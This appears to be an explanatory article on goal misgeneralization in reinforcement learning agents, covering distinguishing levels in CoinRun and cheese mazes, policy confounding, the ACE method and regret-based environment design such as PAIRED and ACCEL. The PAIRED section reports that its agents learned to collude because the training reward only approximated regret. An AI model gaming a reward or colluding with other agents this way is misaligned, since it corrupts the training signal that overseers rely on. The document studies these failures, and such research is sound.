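Training for longer gives the agent more experience of distinguishing levels even if their share stays the same. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. The extra training helped less as the share got smaller.

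The amount of experience in distinguishing levels may explain much of this. When these levels make up 1% of training, an agent that trains for 200 million steps takes about 2 million steps in them, which was enough. At 0.1%, it takes only 200,000, which was too few. Extending training to 1.5 billion steps raises this to 1.5 million, close to the amount that worked at 1%. At 0.01%, even the extended training provides only 150,000.

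The comparison is rough, since the extended experiment used three training runs per setting and the agents improved gradually. Distinguishing levels may also teach an agent less when they are rare, because the ordinary levels in between keep rewarding the old behaviour. Still, it is important to report the length of training alongside the percentage.

Training longer is an inefficient substitute for a better mix of levels. At the smallest shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most methods that seek out high-regret levels did after 200 million.

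### Variety among the added levels

Average scores can hide gaps in what an agent has learned. To find them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze from Cheese in the Corner, kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, and tried the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with a higher share of distinguishing levels generally succeeded at more positions. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly although they coped elsewhere. The researchers tested only one agent for each training setting, so the location of any particular blind spot may be due to chance.

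Adding more levels of the same kind would not necessarily fill such gaps. If designers always move the cheese to the bottom right, an agent could learn to check two corners. A thousand such levels might achieve less than a hundred with the cheese in different places. The maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues is consistent with this, but it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of mistakes that lost reward, because enlarging the region gave the mice more of both.

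Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty of this approach is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety. Designers know to move the coin because they already suspect that the agent is running to the right. Many other features happen to stay the same throughout training, and any of them could serve as a proxy.

### Counterexamples in language models

Researchers have studied the same problem in language models that are trained on large amounts of text, then trained further (fine-tuned) on a particular task. During fine-tuning, a feature that should decide the answer may nearly always appear together with one that shouldn't. An example containing only the misleading feature is a counterexample, and serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level.

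The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a case with no counterexamples. A language model was trained to tell computer code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. Either feature was enough to sort the training data, so language was evidently easier for the model to use.

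Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied how many counterexamples it takes to overcome such a preference. They first measured how easily a small classifier could extract each feature from the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned models with different proportions of counterexamples. Models needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the right feature when it was easier to extract, and many more when the misleading feature was the easier of the two.

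Suppose a task depends on who did what to whom, but a particular word usually gives the answer away. If the model can recognize these roles as easily as the word, it may need few counterexamples or none, according to Lovering and colleagues. They caution that they haven't shown ease of recognition to be the cause, and suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes the right feature easier to recognize. The dish experiment did roughly the reverse by making the wrong feature easier to detect, and domain randomization then failed more often. This supports a causal explanation, though only in a simple game.

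One way to understand the trade-off is to compare the lengths of two descriptions of the training data. The first uses the shortcut and lists every counterexample as an exception, while the second uses the correct rule, which is longer but needs no exceptions. Suppose the correct rule takes 200 more bits to write down than the shortcut, and each exception takes 10 bits. The correct rule then gives the shorter description once there are more than 20 counterexamples, whether they make up 10% of the data or 0.1%. Neural networks don't literally make this calculation, but it illustrates why the number of counterexamples can matter as well as their share, and why a more complex rule requires more of them.

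### Correcting CoinRun without more rewards

All of the agents above received the correct reward in their distinguishing levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claimed that an agent in *CoinRun* could learn to go for the coin without being rewarded in any level where the coin had moved. They used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method of Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked.

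The agent first trained on 100,000 ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right and the usual reward. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. It mostly moved right, and it stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

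A person then looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidate functions scored highly, and chose the function with the right goal. This choice supplied one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins, calculating its own reward with the chosen function. In a second version, nobody chose, and the agent maximized the average of the two functions.

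The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right, with and without jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training only | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging the two candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement because the best agent beat the random one by 16.2 percentage points, while the ordinary agent beat it by only 3.6. The best agent beat the ordinary agent by 12.6 points. A baseline is necessary because the ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of levels while apparently ignoring it.

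The random agent is a weaker baseline than an invisible coin. It doesn't avoid monsters or pits, so a trained agent can beat it just by surviving longer, and the researchers suggest this explains the 3.6 points. Better survival is less likely to explain the improvement with ACE. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to fetch the coin.

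The method still needed distinguishing levels, both to find the two candidates and to train the agent on the chosen one, but it didn't need a correct reward in those levels. That could be useful where designers can create unusual situations but can't score them reliably. The method depends on the right goal being among the candidates and on a person being able to recognize it from an image, which is easy when the candidates are a coin and a wall.

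The best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from dying or getting stuck on the way. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't readily repeat the experiment.

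## Can an agent's own routine hide the variation in its training?

An agent's own actions determine what it experiences in the levels its designers choose. It tries many routes early in training, then settles on one. Two things that vary independently in the environment may always occur together along that route, and the agent can come to rely on the correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, because the policy creates a correlation that the environment doesn't contain. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers created the correlation by always putting the coin at the far right.

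### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal of that colour, −1 for reaching the other one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives the last 10 observations, so the signal remains available for the whole journey.

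While the agent is still wandering, it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so it has to use the signal to choose the right goal. Then it settles into a routine, taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, being on the upper path always means the signal was green. The agent can choose the correct goal from its location alone, and training no longer rewards it for using the signal after the first step.

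The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that has seen green goes up, slips onto the lower path and continues to the purple goal, as it always does from that path.

The agents had been able to cope with the ice earlier in training. Suau and colleagues trained them without ice, using the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm, and periodically tested them on the icy maze. Over 10 runs, the average return in these tests rose at first, then fell once the agents had committed to a route.

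To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched only its colour in the stored observations and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected what the agent did in the top right of the maze. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there, though it still determined the agent's first move.

This can happen only if the two routes don't overlap. If they shared a stretch, the agent's location on that stretch wouldn't reveal the signal, and the agent would still have to remember it. The maze has other shortest routes, so the agents didn't have to choose two that never meet.

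### Enough information, but only on the usual route

A state representation is the part of the available information that the agent's network uses. Suau and colleagues distinguish two standards for it:

- A Markov representation contains enough to predict the reward and what happens next for every state and every action.
- A π-Markov representation contains enough to predict these for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there.

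In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation is the signal and the agent's location. Once the agent follows its routine, its location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. A policy of standing still would need no information, because the same thing happens every time.

An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns +1. If an experimenter intervenes and places it there regardless of the signal, it earns +1 or −1. When both signals are equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so location no longer predicts the reward. Suau and colleagues prove that such a difference must exist somewhere whenever a π-Markov representation leaves out information that a minimal Markov representation needs.

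A routine can also make otherwise irrelevant information useful. In another of their examples, an agent that always takes the same path could navigate by a clock, because it is in the same place every time at step 10. After a single delay, the clock would no longer match the agent's position.

Better memory wouldn't necessarily help. In a game called Diversion, the agent can always see which row it is in, but its usual route stays in the top row. PPO agents learned to ignore which row they were in, then did badly when a diversion sign forced them into the bottom row.

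### Why adding levels may not be enough

A level can contain a situation where the habit would fail but that the agent never reaches. In the ordinary T-Maze, an agent can in principle be on the lower path after a green signal, and going to the purple goal from there would reduce its reward. An agent that keeps to its routine never makes this mistake, so training has nothing to correct.

The share of distinguishing levels can therefore overstate how much evidence the agent gets. Suppose that 10% of levels contain a side room where the habit fails, but the agent enters the room in only one in 50 episodes on those levels. The habit then reduces the agent's reward in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of all episodes. Designers would need to record where the agent goes as well as what they put in the levels.

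Agents that plan ahead can have a similar problem. MuZero, a game-playing program, plans with a model of the game that it learns from its own play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's predictions were less accurate for sequences of actions the agent was less likely to take. Such a model may be a poor guide to what would happen if the agent departed from its routine.

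### Keeping the experience varied

Suau and colleagues tested several ways to keep varied experience in training. The learning algorithm PPO learns from what its current policy does, so its data narrows along with its behaviour. DQN (deep Q-network) also trains on a stored buffer of past experience, which includes routes the agent no longer takes. The table shows how agents performed when something forced them off their usual route. In Key2Door, an agent must fetch a key at the beginning of a corridor before going to a door at the end, and the test starts it near the door without the key.

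| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Got worse after settling on a route | Got worse | Got worse |
| DQN, last 100,000 steps stored | Remained optimal | Remained optimal | Remained optimal |
| Added randomness | Prevented the decline | Helped | Did not help |

DQN also declined in the Frozen T-Maze when its replay buffer held only the last 10,000 steps. Its random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the smaller buffer had discarded all the data from that period. The larger buffer would still have held all of that data at step 100,000. In a much longer run, even the larger buffer would eventually contain only the agent's routine.

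The researchers added randomness in two ways. DQN agents with the small buffer kept choosing a random action 10% of the time instead of ceasing to explore. For PPO, the researchers changed the environment so that a random action replaced the agent's own 20% of the time. With either method, random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should stay further from a cliff.

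### Exploring before starting the task

Exploration can also give an agent experience that its training task doesn't require. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 5-by-5 grid from one corner, then tested them from another. Some agents explored by occasionally acting at random, while others favoured actions they had tried less often. Both kinds learned the best route from the training corner, but only the second kind reliably found the best route from the new corner. The agents stored their estimates in a table with a separate entry for every square, so they couldn't have confused one square with another. To find the route from the new corner, they needed experience of squares that the training route avoided.

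Agents that use neural networks can also draw the wrong conclusion from the squares they do visit. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) built four levels in which an agent starts at one end of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each level has its own background colour and starting position. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, it can choose the right move from the colour alone. If it first wanders between the ends of the cross, it encounters every position with every colour, so colour no longer predicts the right move. A PPO agent solved all four levels but failed on a white background.

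Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up and trains only on the steps after that. This improved performance with the new background colour and in unfamiliar layouts of a four-room maze and a first-person 3D game.

In the four-room maze, an agent that explored throughout training saw more of the environment than the Explore-Go agent, but it did worse in new layouts and estimated future reward less accurately. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that when exploration takes an agent somewhere new, the agent has to learn what good behaviour leads to from there, which is hard if it keeps exploring. Their experiments don't completely rule out other explanations.

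### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used experience from other policies to test and train agents. They trained agents to make a simulated humanoid robot run, then had each agent take over from another mid-run. PPO agents failed in 3.9% of cases when continuing their own runs and in 81.6% when taking over from other PPO agents. For SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that encourages exploration, the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%.

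Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own particular posture. Suau and colleagues regard the failures after a takeover as a simple form of policy confounding. Unfamiliarity could also explain them, since the robot falls over instead of competently doing the wrong thing. Four-legged robots, which are hard to tip over, rarely failed.

Lan and colleagues then trained new SAC agents that often started an episode from a state another agent had reached. Failures after a takeover from an ordinary SAC agent rose from 38.0% to 55.7% when only one other agent supplied these states, perhaps because the new agent adapted too closely to that agent's style of running. Failures fell to 11.4% when eight other agents supplied them, so adding only one more routine may do little good.

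Restarting an agent from states it reached earlier in training can also supply the variety. With SAC agents, this reduced failures to 19.7%. Failures fell to 5.8% when the agent restarted from whichever of five such states had the lowest estimated return, by the agent's own estimate. All of these methods need a simulator that can return to a stored state.

Language models provide a looser parallel. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 models partway through maths problems they could reliably solve and inserted part of each model's own reasoning about a different problem. The models still solved the original problem 74.9% of the time on average, but the model with the best ordinary maths score did so only 33.4% of the time.

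Smaller models that Li and Goyal trained on this model's correct solutions recovered less often than those taught by other models. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rates by 15.3% to 28.9%. Li and Goyal suggest that it helped by exposing the models to their own failed attempts. The experiment doesn't show that any model relied on a correlation created by its own behaviour, and some of the errors had a simpler cause, since keeping the opening paragraph of the original reasoning, where models tend to restate the question, raised recovery above 83.5% for all but two models.

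### Giving routine successes less weight

Varied experience can still have little influence if routine successes dominate training. Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage function, a common component of reinforcement learning, reduces this problem.

PPO and related algorithms give a weight to each action the agent has taken. A positive weight makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. One possible weight is the Q-value, the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The advantage subtracts V, the average return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy:

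A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suau works through an example in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. The locations run from 0 to 6, and moving right from location 6 opens the door. If the network uses only the agent's location, V at location 6 is an average over all visits there, with or without the key. Moving right from location 6 has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, but its advantage depends on how often each case occurs.

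| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as weights, every routine success strongly reinforces moving right at location 6. Moving right without the key has a weight of 0, so the mistake produces no correction. With advantages as weights, a routine success has little weight once the agent is good at the task. In the last row, a single mistake has more than 150 times the weight of a routine success.

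Suau proves a general formula for this:

A = (1 − p) × (Q − Q̃)

Here p is the fraction of cases with the same representation that have this combination of state and action, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. In the first row of the table, the agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of cases. The other cases have an average Q-value of 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523 ≈ 0.305. As p approaches 1, the advantage approaches 0.

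With unlimited data, subtracting V would not change the average update. It matters because agents learn from small batches, which may contain no visits to location 6 without the key. In every such batch, Q-values would push the agent towards the habit, whereas advantages would barely change the agent's behaviour. Using advantages doesn't add the missing visits, though. The last row of the table may also explain why added randomness didn't help in Key2Door. If the agent has two possible actions and a random one replaces its choice 20% of the time, it still makes the best move 90% of the time and almost never reaches location 6 without the key.

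Suau tested the idea in Key2Door, Diversion and the Frozen T-Maze, with 10 runs per setting. Agents trained with advantages did well both on their usual route and off it, while those trained with Q-values did poorly off it. The same pattern appeared with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. All three games were designed to produce policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones.

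The PPO agents in the earlier study had also used advantages but failed. Suau attributes this to normalization, a step in most PPO programs that rescales the advantages within each batch, so that a batch of tiny advantages has as much influence as any other. In Key2Door, normalization did remove the benefit of using advantages. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare cases, helped agents trained with Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

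In that maze, the agents trained with Q-values ended up always taking the upper path for green and the lower path for purple. Those trained with advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze and kept varying their routes. Some of their success may have come from this variety, since an agent that takes either path after either signal can't use its location in place of the signal.

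## Can the training system find the situations where the means fails?

Designers who add distinguishing levels by hand must first suspect which means the agent has learned to pursue. A search program can do part of this work. The designers specify what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese, and the program looks for arrangements in which the current agent loses the most reward. An agent that always runs to the corner loses the most when the cheese is somewhere else, so the search should find levels that penalize this habit.

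Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They wanted agents that could cope with unfamiliar mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used it against goal misgeneralization.

### Choosing levels by regret

The program that chooses the levels is called the adversary. If it looks only for levels where the agent's return is low, the easiest way to produce one is to wall in the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that looked for low returns in Cheese in the Corner. In most settings, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

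Regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return, avoids this problem:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

As before, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is 0 in an unsolvable level, where both terms are 0, and in a level the agent has mastered, where they are equal. It is high only where the agent does much worse than the best policy would.

Suppose an agent pursuing a proxy goal loses 0.8 in reward in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average regret is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, small enough that ordinary training could easily leave the habit uncorrected. An adversary that chooses the levels can select only distinguishing ones, so that the habit loses the agent reward in every level and its average regret rises to 0.8. Once the agent learns to do better in those levels, its regret there falls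 and the adversary moves on to others.

### Minimizing the worst regret

The aim of this kind of training is a policy whose regret is as low as possible under the worst choice of levels:

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

Λ is a distribution over levels, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret under it. This objective is called minimax expected regret. Since an average can't exceed its largest value, the adversary maximizes average regret by choosing only the levels with the highest regret.

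Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any mix of levels in deployment, as long as the adversary could have chosen those levels.

The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then behave optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels, including the one at deployment. The proof does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training, which decided whether Theorem 1 applied.

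However, the same ε is much harder to achieve here. The agent in the example is within 0.008 of the best average return, but its worst-case regret is 0.8. Theorem 2 doesn't show that a learning algorithm can close this gap. It also allows mistakes that lower the return by less than ε. With an ε of 0.05, an agent could still make a 20-step detour for a useless key, which lowers its return by about 0.02 of the maximum.

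A real adversary may also miss the worst levels. If it always finds levels with regret within η of the highest, the bound becomes ε + η. In the example, an adversary that never finds the distinguishing levels falls short of the highest regret by 0.8, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is, but the level space must contain situations where it fails. If every level the program can build puts the cheese in the corner, no search will reveal the habit. The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary finds. Suppose a programming error rewards the agent for touching the dish instead of the cheese in one level in a thousand. An agent that correctly goes for the cheese would have high measured regret in that level, so the adversary would select it often and train the agent to go for the dish. A search for high regret can therefore give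 a rare reward error more influence than it would have in ordinary training.

### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which designers seldom know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates regret using a second agent. A generator network builds a level, and the protagonist (the agent the designers want to use) and the antagonist each play it several times. The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for increasing this difference and the protagonist for reducing it. If neither agent can solve a level, the difference is zero, so the generator gets no reward for building impossible levels.

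The difference in performance between two agents can be a poor estimate of regret. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks in a car-racing game that happened to suit the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, includes PAIRED because its agents learned to collude, which they could do because the training reward only approximated regret. The estimate would also miss a habit that both agents shared. If both ran past a moved coin, the estimated regret would be zero in the level that exposes the mistake.

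### Replaying and editing levels

Jiang and colleagues showed that an adversary doesn't have to build levels itself. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, draws levels at random and keeps the most useful ones in a store called a buffer. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used had room for 4,096 levels and switched at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, the program draws a batch of new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them without learning, and the levels with the highest estimated regret go into the buffer in place of those with the lowest.
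2. In a training round, the program picks levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. The agent plays them and learns from the experience, and the program updates their regret estimates.

There were about two search rounds for each training round. When the program chooses levels for training, it also gives some weight to the age of each estimate, a rule that *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes. Without this rule, the program might never update its estimate for an old level after the agent's performance there had changed.

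The agent learns nothing in the search rounds. Jiang and colleagues prove that learning from the random levels too would weaken the guarantee, because the agent could sacrifice performance in rare levels to do better in common ones. Suppose a share p of the agent's training comes from high-regret levels and returns lie between 0 and 1. Once neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret may be up to 2(1 − p) above the minimum. This limit is 0.2 when p is 0.9, but it is 1 when p is 0.5, which guarantees nothing. In experiments with mazes and racing tracks, the agents that learned only from the buffer did better on unfamiliar levels.

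*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a third kind of round. After a training round, the program makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just played. The agent plays the edited levels without learning, and the program adds those with high estimated regret to the buffer. It may edit these levels again later, so the changes accumulate.

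Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 edits at a time, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting position. In their main experiments, no edit moved the cheese or the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make variants of a distinguishing level it had already found, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The training settings show why variants of a level could matter. In the two cheese games, 200 million training steps amount to about 6,100 training rounds and therefore about 12,200 search rounds. If each search round tries 256 levels, the program examines about 3.1 million levels. It should find about 3,100 distinguishing levels if they make up 0.1% of all levels, but only about 31 if they make up 0.001%. Level replay can return to those 31 levels repeatedly, and ACCEL can also create levels similar to each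 one.

### Two estimates of the best return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods with two estimates of regret. They calculated each regret estimate by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from an estimate of the best return possible there.

- The max-latest estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level.
- The oracle-latest estimate uses the exact best return, calculated by an algorithm that solves the level.

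In the cheese games, the exact calculation finds the shortest path to the cheese. If this path has d steps, the best return is γᵈ⁻¹. In Keys and Chests, the algorithm tries all 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests, and keeps the best. This exact calculation is possible only because the games are small, so the oracle represents a better estimator than designers normally have.

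The max-latest estimate works in any game, but it misses opportunities the agent has never taken. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse always goes to the corner and stays there. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.981, so the true regret is 0.981. The mouse has never received any reward in this level, so the max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0. The level looks worth replaying only after the mouse has reached the cheese by chance at least once.

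### Results in the grid games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same three games, mixes of levels and amounts of training as in their domain randomization experiments. With one exception, in Keys and Chests, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than random draws would. This was usually enough to change what the agent did. In Cheese in the Corner, where domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at even smaller shares.

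The methods differed most when distinguishing levels were very rare. ACCEL with the exact estimate avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share of these levels, down to 0.001%. As the share fell, the adversaries selected fewer distinguishing levels, and every other method eventually failed. Theorem 2 sets no minimum share, so these failures reflect the limits of the search and the estimates. Level replay with the max-latest estimate was the least reliable of the regret-based methods in the cheese games.

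Regret-based training took about twice as long as domain randomization because the agent also played levels it didn't learn from. The extra computing time is unlikely to explain the results, since domain randomization still did worse in Cheese on a Dish even when it ran for much longer.

Adding copies of the dish layer made the proxy more conspicuous. This made domain randomization fail more often but hardly affected the regret-based methods, whose adversaries selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate however many copies there were. This makes sense, because a level's score depends on how much reward the agent loses there, whichever feature caused the loss.

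In another experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a square around the corner. The researchers then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly for every size of square. The regret-based methods trained agents on the restricted levels more often than random sampling would have, and in some cases those agents learned to reach cheese outside the square. Repeated training on a narrow set of counterexamples can therefore help agents handle situations beyond that set, but not reliably.

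The map of 122 cheese positions in a single maze shows that, with the same share of distinguishing levels, agents trained with a more advanced method generally succeeded at more positions. They still failed at some positions where the cheese was accessible. An agent that had minimized its worst-case regret would have no such failures, because the adversary could concentrate on any position where one occurred.

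### Starting with no distinguishing levels

When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, neither level replay nor the main version of ACCEL could find any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit. In the least restricted version, the program made 11 ordinary edits to a level and then one that could change its type. This last edit moved the cheese to a random place, moved the cheese and the dish separately, or made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability.

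With these edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even though the original distribution had none, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization. Nobody told the adversary which levels were distinguishing, but the designers had given it an edit that easily produced them. The designers had to realize that the cheese could move, though they didn't need to know that the mouse was going to the corner. Finding the feature that mattered would have been a harder test if two hundred others could also have varied.

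A more restricted version shows the value of building on levels already found. In this version, the last edit made a level distinguishing only as often as a random draw would, so most edited copies of a distinguishing level became ordinary again. It did worse than the main version, whose edits preserved the level's type. Mixing the two kinds of edit gave results in between.

### Why the search failed in Keys and Chests

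In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. It is the exception mentioned above, since its adversary failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the exact estimate succeeded in the same game, so the max-latest estimate caused the failure.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance in a distinguishing level, because chests are much scarcer there than in an ordinary level. If the agent has never opened the chests efficiently, an estimate of the best possible return based on its own record is too low, so the level appears to have little regret.

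This can reverse the adversary's priorities. In the earlier example, an agent that first fetched every key earned about 1.78 in a level where the best return was 2.944, so its true regret was about 1.16. Suppose its record in this level is 1.9, which makes the max-latest estimate only 0.12. Suppose also that the same agent averages 2.6 in an ordinary level and has a record of 2.9 there, for an estimated regret of 0.3. The adversary would choose the ordinary level, although the agent has much more to gain in the first.

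Editing levels appears to have made the problem worse. ACCEL makes variants of whatever levels score well, so a biased estimate of regret can fill the buffer with more of the wrong levels. The bias also affected level replay, but less severely. A more powerful search therefore helps only when the regret estimate is good enough.

This problem extends beyond one game because habits tend to keep an agent from discovering better behaviour. An agent that seldom leaves its routine rarely scores high enough to show that the routine is wasteful. The max-latest estimate is therefore likely to be least reliable when the habit is most consistent.

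### What practical estimates measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined two common estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. One, MaxMC, compares the best return so far with the return the agent's value network predicts. The other averages the amounts by which results exceeded the network's predictions. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared both estimates for each level with the agent's success rate on it.

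Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the agent solved only some of the time. MaxMC correlated slightly with success, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network made poor predictions because the robot could see only part of its surroundings. They also found that true regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, which agrees with the exact estimate's results in the grid games.

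They instead score each level by its learnability, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The agent plays 5,000 random levels, then trains on a mixture of the 1,000 with the highest learnability and new random levels. This method outperformed level replay and ACCEL in four sets of tasks, including mazes and robot navigation.

Learnability could be a poor way to find an entrenched habit, though. The table compares three scores, ignoring discounting, for a level where success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a perfect agent would always succeed.

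| Agent's success rate | True regret | Best return so far minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 after one success | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always goes to the corner falls in the first row when the cheese is elsewhere. True regret gives this level the highest priority, while the other two scores give it none. If the mouse finds the cheese once in 20 attempts, the second score detects the problem, but learnability still ranks the level far below one the mouse solves half the time. Preferring the half-solved level makes sense if the aim is fast progress, because an agent learns little from repeated failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

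Other researchers have tried to improve the estimate of regret. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what will happen in a level. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a score called maximised negative advantage, which they found better at identifying challenging levels. When they combined it with a generator that gets more frequent feedback as it builds a level, it outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. Testing these scores in Keys and Chests would show whether they solve the problem that ACCEL failed to solve.

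### Regret that training can't reduce

Even a perfect measure of regret can direct training to the wrong levels if the agent lacks information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't reduce it.

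Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never finds the goal. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent can satisfy the minimax regret objective without learning to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

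A habit could survive in the same way. If running past the coin gives a regret of 0.8 and some unrelated level has an unavoidable regret of 1, the adversary maximizes regret by selecting that level rather than the ones that expose the habit. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that the agent can see the whole level. When it can't, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound grows by the worst-case unavoidable regret minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. Here that difference could be 1 − 0 = 1, so the habit's regret of 0.8 would be within the bound.

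As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose repeating the minimization on the remaining levels. They first find a policy that minimizes the worst regret and note which levels the adversary chose. They then fix the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could arise in those levels. A new adversary chooses from the other levels, and training changes the agent's behaviour only for sequences that aren't already fixed. The process continues until an adversary has chosen every level.

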